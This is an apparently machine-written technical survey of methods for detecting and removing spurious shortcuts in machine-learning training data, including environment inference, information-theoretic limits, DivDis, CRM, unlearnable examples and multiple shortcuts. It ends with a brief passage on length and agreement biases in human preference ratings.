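| First coordinate | second | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| Input features | first | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| Input features and label | first | 71.1% | 58.9% |

Ordinary training had a worst accuracy of 16.6%, so the uninformative coordinate was practically no help.

### Side information in real data

On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, and the researchers selected the images so that sex was a shortcut. They withheld sex from ZIN and gave it up to seven other annotations from the dataset: youth, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, a big nose, bags under the eyes and chubbiness.

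| Method | Average test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN, one annotation | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four annotations | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN, seven annotations | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM, environments based on sex | 78.4% | 75.0% |

One annotation made no difference, but seven closed more than two thirds of the gap in worst accuracy between ordinary training and IRM. This fits the second condition, because more annotations allow more ways to divide the data. Sex did predict smiling more strongly in some of the environments ZIN inferred than in others.

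The first condition is more doubtful here because smiling lifts the cheeks, so an annotator's judgement about cheekbones may partly reflect the smile. Either this did little harm or the benefit of the other annotations outweighed it. Developers cannot check the condition directly, because computing H(Y|C) requires knowing the core features.

A test on satellite data shows how hard it is to judge side information in advance. Models trained on data from outside Africa had to identify types of land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with location as side information and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower result to climate helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition. But location presumably helps to predict it too. EIIL reached 64.8% without side information, possibly because its reference model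 happened to learn the shortcut.

### Assuming that one feature is stronger

An assumption about how well each feature predicts the label can replace side information. In the digit example, developers would conclude that colour is the shortcut if they assumed that the shortcut always predicts the label better than the core feature does, and that colour is the core feature if they assumed the reverse. They cannot tell from the pooled data which assumption is right.

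Real datasets do not support a general rule for telling shortcuts from core features. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features in several datasets by their mutual information with the label. The top 20 included several groups that the model used more as shortcuts than as core features, and others that it used more as core features.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, look for a weaker assumption. They study graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, in which one part is the core feature and another is the shortcut. They first assume that every shortcut's relation to the label differs between at least two training environments while the core feature's relation stays the same (variation sufficiency). They also assume that the shortcut and the core feature are never equally informative (variation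 consistency), which they interpret as one being stronger than the other in every environment. This excludes a core feature that is right 80% of the time paired with a shortcut that is right 90% of the time in one environment but 70% in another.

They say that these assumptions resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but both digit stories satisfy them. In each story, the shortcut varies between environments and the core feature does not, and colour is the better predictor in all four environments. The pooled data are still identical, so a method that uses only those data must give the same answer in both stories.

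Their method, GALA, trains an assistant model in the ordinary way and separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the part that graphs with the same label have most in common across the two sets. The third condition of the supporting theorem is that, given the label, the shortcut in one set must carry no information about the shortcut in the other. Whether this holds depends on how the assistant divides the data, so that division largely determines which feature GALA treats as the core one. In the digit example, an assistant that relies on colour would lead GALA to choose shape, which is correct in the first story and wrong in the second.

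GALA nevertheless did well in tests where the shortcut was weaker than the core feature and in tests where it was stronger. Two earlier methods, CIGA and DisC, each assume one case: CIGA that the shortcut is weaker, and DisC that it is stronger. The first column shows how strongly each feature is linked to the label, with the core feature first and the shortcut second.

| Core, shortcut | Ordinary training | CIGA | DisC | GALA |
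|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6 | 77.3% | 84.0% | 60.5% | 84.3% |
| 0.8, 0.7 | 75.7% | 83.2% | 54.3% | 83.7% |
| 0.8, 0.9 | 51.4% | 57.9% | 45.1% | 76.4% |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 42.7% | 43.6% | 39.4% | 72.5% |

None of these datasets is the mirror image of another, so the results don't contradict the impossibility theorem. GALA's theorem also assumes that the size of the core part is known, which is information beyond the graphs and labels.

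### Assuming that the shortcut varies more

Developers could also assume that the shortcut's link to the label varies more across environments than the core feature's does. This is reasonable if the core feature causes the label and the shortcut reflects how people collected the data. But developers can only use this assumption if they can see the variation. The pooled digit data does not record which environment each image came from, so they cannot see which feature's link to the label varied more.

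Lin and colleagues tested heterogeneous risk minimisation, which tries to recover the environments by clustering the examples. On their simulated data, where the model had to classify examples from different times, its accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. On house prices, where the test houses were newer than the training houses, its mean squared error was 0.46, slightly better than the 0.48 from ordinary training. ZIN, which used the year of construction as side information, reduced the error to 0.33.

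### Conditions for inferred groups

In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues give two necessary conditions for learning from groups that an algorithm has inferred. They assume that the core and shortcut features are independent among examples with the same label, so that, for example, cows look the same on grass and on sand.

The first condition, falsity exposure, is that no function of the shortcuts predicts the label equally well in every group, as already described for inferred groups. The second, label balance, is that every group has the same proportion of each label. Without label balance, the core feature may predict the label differently from group to group, like the half-hidden animal in countries with different shares of cows. Invariant learning would then reject the core feature.

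EIIL meets both conditions on Colored MNIST but not always on real data. On MultiNLI, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one of its groups and 0.17 in the other. Chen and colleagues' alternative, SCILL, uses a reference model's predictions to form groups in which those predictions carry as little information as possible about the label. It then reweights the examples to balance the labels.

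On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that judge by overlapping words, SCILL reached 69.8% accuracy and EIIL 65.4%, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. For these results, both methods used IRM as the final step, with settings chosen on the inferred groups.

SCILL's guarantee still requires a reference model that uses only the shortcut and predicts the label from it as well as possible. In the sentence-pair experiment, the reference model used hand-designed syntactic features, so it relied on human knowledge about the likely shortcut that the training data could not supply.

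### When a built-in preference is right

The theorem concerns what the data determine, not what a particular network will learn. Every learning method favors some features, such as those that are easier to compute or more common. These preferences act as additional assumptions, and a method can succeed where they happen to be right. EIIL's 67.2% on Colored MNIST and ordinary training's 80.1% on MCOLOR are real successes.

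Some recent methods use an explicit assumption to tell the shortcut from the core feature, such as the "strong spurious assumption" in *Let Samples Speak*. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a formula for when its simplified network learns the shortcut first. The formula depends on the strengths of the two features, which the paper treats as unknown, so developers can't use it alone to check whether their data meet the condition.

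High scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence of how often such preferences are right. Waterbirds and CelebA became debiasing benchmarks partly because ordinary networks rely on the shortcut there, which is what many of the methods assume. In a dataset where networks already rely on the core feature, the same methods could make things worse, as EIIL did on MCOLOR.

A little information from outside the training data can be enough to choose between preferences. Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data with the kind of change expected in deployment, and choosing a reference model that does much worse on the validation data than on the training data. In the digit example, developers could count how often colour agrees with the label in ten images from the test environment. They would expect about one agreement if shape is the core feature and eight or nine if colour is. A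 cut-off at five would give the wrong answer less than once in 500 attempts.

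## Can a model be debiased when no training example contradicts the shortcut?

Suppose all 500 cows in the training set stand on grass and all 500 camels stand on sand. The background then determines the label, so the conditional entropy of the label given the background, H(Y|A), is zero. A classifier that uses only the background gets every training photo right, and so does one that uses only the animal.

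Other classifiers also fit the training data perfectly, because two of the four groups have no training examples and the training loss does not depend on how a classifier would label examples from those groups.

| Rule | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the animal | cow | camel |
| Follow the background | camel | cow |
| Answer "cow" if there is a cow or grass | cow | cow |
| Answer "camel" if there is a camel or sand | camel | camel |

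Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that without further assumptions, accuracy on data like the training data cannot guide the choice between models that rely on the shortcut and models that don't. The right assumption depends on the task. Shape is a sensible feature to rely on for recognising animals, but colour may be better for traffic signs.

The methods in the previous sections lack the data they need here. There are no conflicting photos to reweight, the background predicts the label perfectly in every environment, and a bias-capturing model makes no mistakes. Lin and colleagues' theorem covers developers who have conflicting examples but cannot tell which feature is the shortcut. Here, even if developers know that the background is the shortcut, no photo in the archive would penalise a network for using it.

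### A limit on removing the shortcut

Many debiasing methods try to remove information about the shortcut from a network's representation. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove a limit on this strategy. For any representation Z,

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A),

where I is mutual information, Y the label and A the shortcut. The chain rule for mutual information gives a short proof:

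I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A,Y) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

The first inequality holds because Z gives at least as much information about the shortcut and the label together as about the label alone. The chain rule splits this total into information about the shortcut and any further information about the label, which cannot exceed the uncertainty about the label that remains once the shortcut is known.

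If the shortcut A fully determines the label Y, so that H(Y|A) = 0, then a representation Z that contains no information about A also contains none about Y, and a classifier that uses only Z can only guess.

Li and colleagues then tested how existing methods behave as the shortcut approaches this limit. In their version of Colored MNIST, each digit has its own colour with some random variation, and less variation makes the colour more predictive of the digit. Earlier papers had reported results only for variances between 0.02 and 0.05. Below that range, every method had a breaking point, where its accuracy on randomly coloured digits became indistinguishable from that of ordinary training. Four methods reached it at variances of 0.002, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.012. With no variation at all, every method performed close to chance.

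One experiment on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and sex as the shortcut, removed all the blond men and dark-haired women from the training set, leaving 89,754 images. Ordinary training then reached 66.1% accuracy on a balanced test set, and six debiasing methods, including LfF, reached between 63.2% and 66.8%. On the half of the test set made up of blond men and dark-haired women, ordinary training reached only 33.9% accuracy, and no debiasing method did noticeably better.

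The methods failed more completely on Adult, the census dataset, with income as the label and sex as the shortcut. They all scored between 50% and 51% on balanced data and below 2% on the conflicting records, so their predictions followed sex almost perfectly.

### What does the bound rule out?

Even in the extreme case, the bound does not exclude a good classifier, such as one that looks only at the animal. The quantities in the bound depend on the data distribution, and Li and colleagues measured the information about the shortcut on the training set. If every cow in that set stands on grass, a classifier that recognizes cows by looking only at the animal still provides information about the background.

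The table shows this for a classifier that recognises the animal perfectly and ignores the background, when both labels are equally common.

| Share of conflicting photos | H(Y\|A) | Information about the label | Information about the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The classifier is the same in every row and satisfies the bound exactly each time. On balanced photos, its output contains no information about the background. When 5% of the photos are conflicting, its output contains 0.71 bits about the background, only because animals and backgrounds usually go together. Reducing this to zero would limit the output's information about the label to 0.29 bits, and the classifier would have to mislabel about a fifth of the photos.

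The bound does rule out removing all information about the shortcut, as measured on the training data, while still predicting the label. If the label Y and the shortcut A determine each other, I(Z;A) equals I(Z;Y) for every representation Z. A penalty on information about the background is then also a penalty on information about the label, and it is the same for a network that detects grass as for one that detects cows. Increasing the penalty lowers accuracy without favouring the network that detects cows.

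The measurements on CelebA have the same problem. The estimated information about sex was 0.57 nats for ordinary training and between 0.55 and 0.57 nats for the debiasing methods. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods failed to remove the bias. But a network that used only hair would also have scored 0.57, because hair colour determines sex in those training images. The low accuracy on conflicting test images is much better evidence of failure.

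Even without conflicting examples, the networks learned some of the core feature. They reached 66% on CelebA, whereas a classifier that used only sex would get 50% on a balanced test set, so the other 16 points must come from hair colour or something that accompanies it. *SABAF* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the paper, attributes the methods' above-chance results to remaining information about sex, but that information cannot account for the extra 16 points.

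### Using outside images to separate the two

To go further, developers need information from outside the labelled data. *SABAF* proves that the shortcut can be removed while keeping the label only if there is a possible distribution, with the same overall frequencies of inputs, labels and shortcut values, in which the shortcut does not determine the label. Cows and camels easily meet this requirement, because a cow could stand on sand. The practical difficulty is getting data from such a distribution.

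The method in the paper uses outside images labeled for the shortcut, in this case sex, but not for the target. It trains a filter that removes information about sex from a face image and leaves everything else unchanged. An encoder compresses the image, and a training penalty reduces the information about sex in the compressed version. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the compressed version and a separate sex label. To filter an image, developers give the decoder a neutral value instead of the true label. They apply the filter to the training images and train an ordinary classifier on the results.

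If the filter trains only on the original images, it cannot learn that hair and sex are separate. Hair and sex vary independently in the outside images, so the filter can learn from them to change one and keep the other.

| Training | CelebA, balanced | CelebA, conflicting | Adult, balanced | Adult, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 33.9% | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Filter, no outside data | 66.3% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 0.6% |
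| Filter, outside data | 71.5% | 47.2% | 74.9% | 57.6% |

The outside data for CelebA came from another collection of face photographs, and computer-generated faces worked about equally well. The larger gain on Adult is less impressive than it looks because the additional data were the original training records without their income labels, including the conflicting records that the researchers had removed. In most applications, outside data would resemble the training data less closely.

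### Diversify and disambiguate

The filter requires developers to know the shortcut and label it. DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), avoids this requirement. It finds several classifiers that fit the training data, then uses a few new labels to choose between them. It also needs unlabelled data from the place where people will use the model. In the paper's cows and camels example, this means photos that include some cows on sand or camels on grass.

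The classifiers are separate output layers, or heads, on top of one shared network. In the first stage, DivDis trains them to minimise

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ),

where the middle sum covers all pairs of heads. L is each head's ordinary loss on the labelled photos, so every head must learn to label cows on grass and camels on sand. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled photos. D measures how far a head's predicted share of each label is from an expected share, which prevents a head from calling every new photo a cow.

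Lee and colleagues use mutual information rather than rewarding disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite always disagree but rely on the same feature. If each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the unlabelled photos, the animal rule and the background rule agree on half of them and their mutual information is zero. No other pair of the four rules in the first table is independent. For example, the two rules with "or" share 0.12 bits, and they predict the wrong proportions of cows.

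In the second stage, developers label a few of the photos on which the heads disagree most and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them. If one head has learned the animal and the other the background, one labeled photo of a cow on sand is enough to choose between them. Developers can instead choose a head by inspecting which parts of a training image each one relies on, which requires no new labels.

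Lee and colleagues removed all conflicting images from the Waterbirds training set. DivDis with two heads then reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using new labels to choose between them, as in the second stage of DivDis, raised this only to 36.0%, so the gain depends on the first stage. Another experiment used images that pair a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, where ordinary networks rely on the digit. When the vehicle determined the label, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy, compared with about 50% for ordinary training, JTT and group DRO.

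On the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA without conflicting training images, DivDis with four new labels did better on the worst group than two other methods did with 128. One of those methods added the labelled images to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain the last layer. The comparison shows that choosing between two trained classifiers takes far fewer labels than training a network to use a new feature. But DivDis also had the advantage of a set of unlabelled images from the test distribution, which the other methods did not use.

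DivDis was less successful on the original CelebA, where some training examples contradict the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT when JTT's settings were chosen using group labels.

### The wrong unlabelled photos

The unlabelled photos determine which pairs of classifiers DivDis prefers. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. D-BAT trains one model in the ordinary way and then a second that disagrees with it on as many unlabelled examples as possible. The researchers varied how often the shortcut pointed to the correct label in the unlabelled data.

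DivDis worked best when the shortcut agreed with the true label in 50% of the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT when it agreed in 0%. In the cow and camel example, if every unlabelled photo is conflicting, the animal and background rules always disagree. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis penalises it because each prediction then determines the other. If only half of the photos are conflicting, a model that always disagrees with the background rule has to label cows on grass as camels, which contradicts the training labels. In the experiments, moving away from a method's best percentage lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and adjusting the strength of the disagreement term did not make up for it.

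When the shortcut is always right in the unlabelled data too, both methods do no better than chance, so adding more photos from the original archive would not help. Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating the share of unlabelled examples where the shortcut is right and combining the two kinds of disagreement accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable share.

Even with suitable unlabelled data, disagreement alone does not ensure that a head relies on the animal. A head could follow the background on an arbitrary half of the balanced photos and contradict it on the rest, making its predictions independent of the background head's. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n test examples, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the training data, agree pairwise on at most half of the test examples, and each get at most half of them right. With two test photos, for instance,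 one classifier could mislabel only the first, another only the second, and a third both.

In practice, a bias toward simple, coherent features keeps networks from learning such arbitrary rules, and which features count as simple depends on the network. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and kinds of pre-training on the version of Waterbirds without conflicting images. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower with the second-best choice than with the best, and adding heads did not close the gap. With its second-best choice, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4%.

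The best architecture also depended on the unlabelled data. In a test of D-BAT on small photographs, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, reached 56.7%. With the same training data but a different set of unlabelled photographs, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the convolutional network reached 77.0%. A developer could not have found the better network by checking accuracy on the training distribution.

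The data may also contain more than two predictive features. Teney and colleagues found many in real image datasets, so the two heads could each learn a different unwanted one. Their method trains a larger set of models and penalises any two that are sensitive to the same changes in an image. Choosing between the models still requires outside information.

### Filling in a missing combination

Sometimes only one group is missing. If the archive has cows on grass, camels on sand and cows on sand, but no camels on grass, the cows on sand show that the background does not determine the label. As the empty-group case showed, reweighting can still produce a classifier that predicts "cow" whenever it detects grass. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a model can infer what the missing group looks like.

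They assume that the animal and the background contribute separately to how likely an image is:

p(x | animal, background) ∝ exp[−E₁(x, animal) − E₂(x, background)].

E₁ measures how poorly the image x fits the animal, and E₂ measures how poorly it fits the background. No term depends on the combination of animal and background. This assumption would fail if, for example, camels looked different on grass because they always lay down there.

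For every image, the sum for a camel on grass then follows from the groups that do occur:

(camel, grass) = (camel, sand) − (cow, sand) + (cow, grass).

The terms for "cow" and "sand" cancel. With only the two aligned groups, this calculation is impossible. The data determine the sum for a cow on grass, but not how much of it comes from the cow and how much from the grass, so the sum for a cow on sand remains undetermined.

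A model can extrapolate to a new group if the group's attribute vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for observed groups, with weights that add up to one. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of such groups the discrete affine hull, and prove that extrapolation beyond it is impossible without further assumptions. For two attributes, the observed combinations must all be linked through shared attribute values. If ten digits each appear only in their own colour, the ten pairs are unconnected. Adding nine suitable combinations can connect them, and the resulting 19 are enough to determine the rest of the 100 possible combinations.

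CRM needs training images labeled with both the animal (the class) and the background (the shortcut). It trains a network to predict the two together, using a score for each animal, a score for each background and an offset for each group, or animal-background combination, seen in training. It then calculates an offset for the missing group from the training images and treats all groups as equally common. To predict the animal, it sums each animal's probabilities over all backgrounds.

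The table gives worst-group accuracy when one group is missing from the training and validation data, averaged over the choice of group. Logit correction is another method that uses group labels to adjust a network's scores.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM | CRM, no group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
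| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 74.7% |

CRM loses between 7 and 16 points when a group is missing, and group DRO loses more than 20 on each dataset. Without the calculated offset, CRM reached only 55.7% on Waterbirds. NICO++ contains objects in different surroundings, divided into 360 groups, some already absent from the training data. CRM scored 40.3% on it and group DRO 36.7%. CRM's guarantee requires the additive assumption to hold and the classifier to be perfectly trained, and the experiments do not show which condition was further from being met on this harder dataset.

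### Data made unlearnable on purpose

People can also create a perfect shortcut deliberately. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) propose doing this to protect photographs that people post online but do not want companies to train on. They add a faint pattern to every image, changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network that trains on these images learns the pattern and then fails on ordinary photographs, which lack it.

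To make the patterns, Huang and colleagues train a network for a few steps, change the patterns to reduce its loss further, and repeat both steps until the network makes almost no training errors. When all images of a class share a pattern, H(Y|A) is zero. With these shared patterns, test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, fell from 95.0% to 16.4%. It fell to 19.9% when each image had its own pattern, which makes the link between pattern and label less direct.

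A random pattern for each class also prevented learning, but only after about 15 passes through the data. Before that, networks had learned a good deal about the images, so developers could defeat the protection by stopping training early. The usual assumption that networks learn the shortcut first would be wrong for a shortcut of this kind.

*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes a way to check whether a network relies on the added patterns, which is to add a class's pattern to each test image. If it does, accuracy should be close to 100% when the pattern belongs to the correct class, close to 0% when it belongs to another class, and at chance when it is chosen at random. In related tests on CIFAR-10, *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) finds that networks learn the added patterns rather than the original images.

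Mixing in clean images should help, because the network has to learn their content to label them. They are neutral examples, like the indoor photos of cows and camels. The network could still use the pattern in images that have it and the content in the rest, but it would then classify clean test images well. However, in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding an unlearnable version of the other half lowered this to 69.68%. Training on the whole clean dataset gave 95.12%. A simple pattern might do less damage, because the paper's method is designed to raise the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, not just to add an easy shortcut.

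When every training image contains the added shortcut pattern, knowing what kind of pattern to expect can make up for the lack of examples that contradict it. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, restored accuracy to about 85%. These changes are as large as the added pattern, so they can disrupt it without obscuring the object in the image.

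The same remedy is less effective against the patterns in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), which change a single pixel. Erasing random patches of each training image works better, because it sometimes removes that pixel and forces the network to use the rest of the image. Both remedies work less well on a dataset that combines the two kinds of pattern. Knowing that a shortcut is simple is therefore not enough to choose a remedy, because a faint pattern across the whole image and a single bright pixel respond best to different ones.

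Pre-training on other images offers more general help, because the network starts with features for recognising objects. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10 with Huang and colleagues' patterns, a standard network reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% on clean images. With five other kinds of pattern, it reached between 23% and 83%. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced the pre-trained layers one by one with random ones, so the improvement came from the pre-training.

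The value of pre-training depends on how relevant it is to the new task. On photographs of house numbers, the same ImageNet-trained network reached only 37.6% accuracy when the training images carried Huang and colleagues' patterns, compared with 91.0% when they were clean, perhaps because networks learn more about objects than about digits from ImageNet. Pre-trained networks also did badly on Waterbirds when no training image contradicted the shortcut, unless they had further help. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tests unlearnable examples on pre-trained networks, including some with frozen layers, because people who use data without permission will rarely train from scratch.

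*When Priors Backfire* also presents BAIT, a pattern that overcomes pre-training. The researchers first train a network on correctly labeled images that carry their own class's pattern. They then put another class's pattern on each image and adjust that pattern until the network predicts the other class. These images are artificial conflicting examples labeled by pattern instead of object, so this process selects patterns strong enough to override what the network has learned about the object. With BAIT, the pre-trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Shortcuts that arise by accident have not gone through this selection, so pre-training may help more against them.

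## What happens when the data contain several shortcuts, as human ratings do?

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Suppose 95% of the cows in a set of photos stand near a fence and the rest near a palm tree, while 95% of the camels stand near a palm tree and the rest near a fence. Among photos of the same animal, the object nearby is unrelated to whether the background is grass or sand. Developers who know only about the background reweight the photos so that grass and sand are equally common behind both animals. The background then no longer predicts the label, but the object still predicts it 95% of the time.

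A linear model shows where the reliance goes. It has three inputs, for the background, the object and the animal, each +1 if it points to "cow" and −1 if it points to "camel". The animal input is right 92% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the other two inputs. Minimising the squared error gives these weights:

| | Background | Object | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reweighting | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
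| After reweighting | 0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The two remaining weights, on the animal and the object, grow by the same factor, because the data don't show that the object is the wrong feature to use. Before the correction, the model labelled 92% of cows on grass near a palm tree correctly, because the background and the object cancelled out and the label depended on the animal. After the correction, it gets all of them wrong, and its accuracy on a balanced set of photos falls from 71% to 50%.

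### Cars with two shortcuts

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. Each image shows a car on a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. City cars usually appear in places like alleys, with objects like fire hydrants beside them, while country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, with animals like cows beside them.

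Each shortcut matches the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, and the two are independent among cars of the same type. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25% (20 images). The test set is balanced. The table gives accuracy on the training mixture of groups, then the drop in percentage points when one or both shortcuts point to the wrong label.

| Method and shortcut labels | Training mixture | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
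|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background only | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object only | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling, object only | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling, both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

When only one of two shortcuts is labeled, group DRO and subsampling reduce the model's reliance on that shortcut but increase its reliance on the other. Labeling both solves most of the problem, but each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups, and the smallest groups become tiny. Subsampling with both labels keeps about 10 images from each of eight groups, which explains its low accuracy.

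Methods that look for conflicting examples in a network's early mistakes have a related problem, because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When JTT collected mistakes after one pass, the drop in accuracy from a wrong background shrank to 8.1 points, but the drop from a wrong object grew to 13.3. When it collected them after two passes, the drop was 23.3 points for a wrong background and 5.3 for a wrong object.

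Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training photos of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer on restyled images, which should reduce reliance on texture, seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. Adding the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But this difference is only three of the 50 test images of cartons, so UrbanCars provides stronger evidence of a trade-off.

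One remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, using images altered to break that shortcut. Another classifier sets the weight given to each layer's prediction for a new image. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses were only 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no shortcut labels, but developers must list all the shortcuts and have a way to alter each one.

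### Why naming the shortcuts may not help

Many developers keep CLIP, a large model trained to match images with captions, frozen and train only a small classifier on its features. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, developers can describe a shortcut in words and remove the corresponding directions from the image features. One such method, PRISM, uses a language model to list likely shortcuts based on the class names.

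Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues tested this approach on UrbanCars in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (October 2026). They trained the same kind of linear classifier on each set of features. The last three columns give the lowest accuracy among groups where the background, the object or both point to the wrong label.

| Features | Overall | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
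|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 81.2% | 68.6% | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| PRISM, shortcuts from a language model | 61.5% | 32.3% | 33.1% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, true shortcuts | 67.9% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 17.7% |
| Pair-based method | 90.6% | 85.2% | 83.6% | 81.2% |

The groups are small, with about 62 test images each, so 38.7% corresponds to 24 correct answers and 3.2% to two. Even so, PRISM clearly did harm. A language model can predict that trucks often appear on country roads, but the object beside the car depends on how the researchers assembled the images, which is hard to predict from general knowledge.

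PRISM did better when given the true shortcuts, but still did much worse than the unchanged features. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's representation. The directions for their descriptions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means they coincide. Removing one therefore leaves about 81% of the other's length, which a classifier can still use.

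Overlap explains why removing a single shortcut is not enough, but PRISM had the names of both. If reliance had only moved from one shortcut to the other, accuracy should have improved for wrong backgrounds or for wrong objects, but it fell for both. This better fits another explanation the researchers mention, that removing several directions also removes information about the cars.

Some methods that edit CLIP's features or text descriptions avoid this failure. The best existing method reached 61.3% on the hardest groups when the researchers classified images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, instead of training a linear classifier. PRISM also improved on the unchanged features in several tests with a single shortcut.

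### Separating images that look too similar

Mertia and colleagues developed the pair-based method in the last row, which works without names or labels for the shortcuts. It starts from pairs of training images that show different kinds of car but have very similar CLIP features. Of all 16 million pairs of a city car and a country car, 18.1% share a background type, an object type or both. Of the 986 pairs that exceed the method's similarity threshold, 94.8% share at least one, and almost half share both.

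The method then learns a linear map that changes the features so as to push these pairs apart. It also pulls together pairs of the same class that have dissimilar features. If s is the similarity of a pair after the map, the loss is

average of max(0, s − m₁) over the first kind of pair + average of max(0, m₂ − s) over the second,

where m₁ and m₂ are limits beyond which a pair no longer affects training. Two cars that share a background and an object differ mainly in the car itself, so pushing them apart strengthens the features that distinguish the cars. In a test of the separate parts, pushing alone gave 48.4% on the hardest groups, pulling alone 6.5% and both together 83.9%.

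The method assumes that each class has a shortcut value that appears in most of its images and in only a minority of any other class's images. When two images from different classes share such a value, one must be aligned with the shortcut and the other must conflict with it. This assumption would fail if grass were the usual background for both cows and horses, because a cow and a horse on grass would both be aligned. It also excludes the photographer's marker, which appeared in only 19% of the cow photos. If no training image conflicted with any shortcut, there would be no pairs of one aligned and one conflicting image.

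Similarity can also arise without a shortcut, since some vans look like hatchbacks. The researchers chose the thresholds using validation data, which is balanced in UrbanCars, so their choice benefited from data without the shortcuts.

### Shortcuts in human ratings

People who rate a language model's answers respond to many features at once. Developers commonly show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model to score answers so that preferred ones tend to score higher. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

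Length, agreement with the user and a confident tone are common shortcuts in human ratings. If raters usually prefer the longer answer, a comparison is an aligned example when the longer answer won and a conflicting example when the shorter one did.

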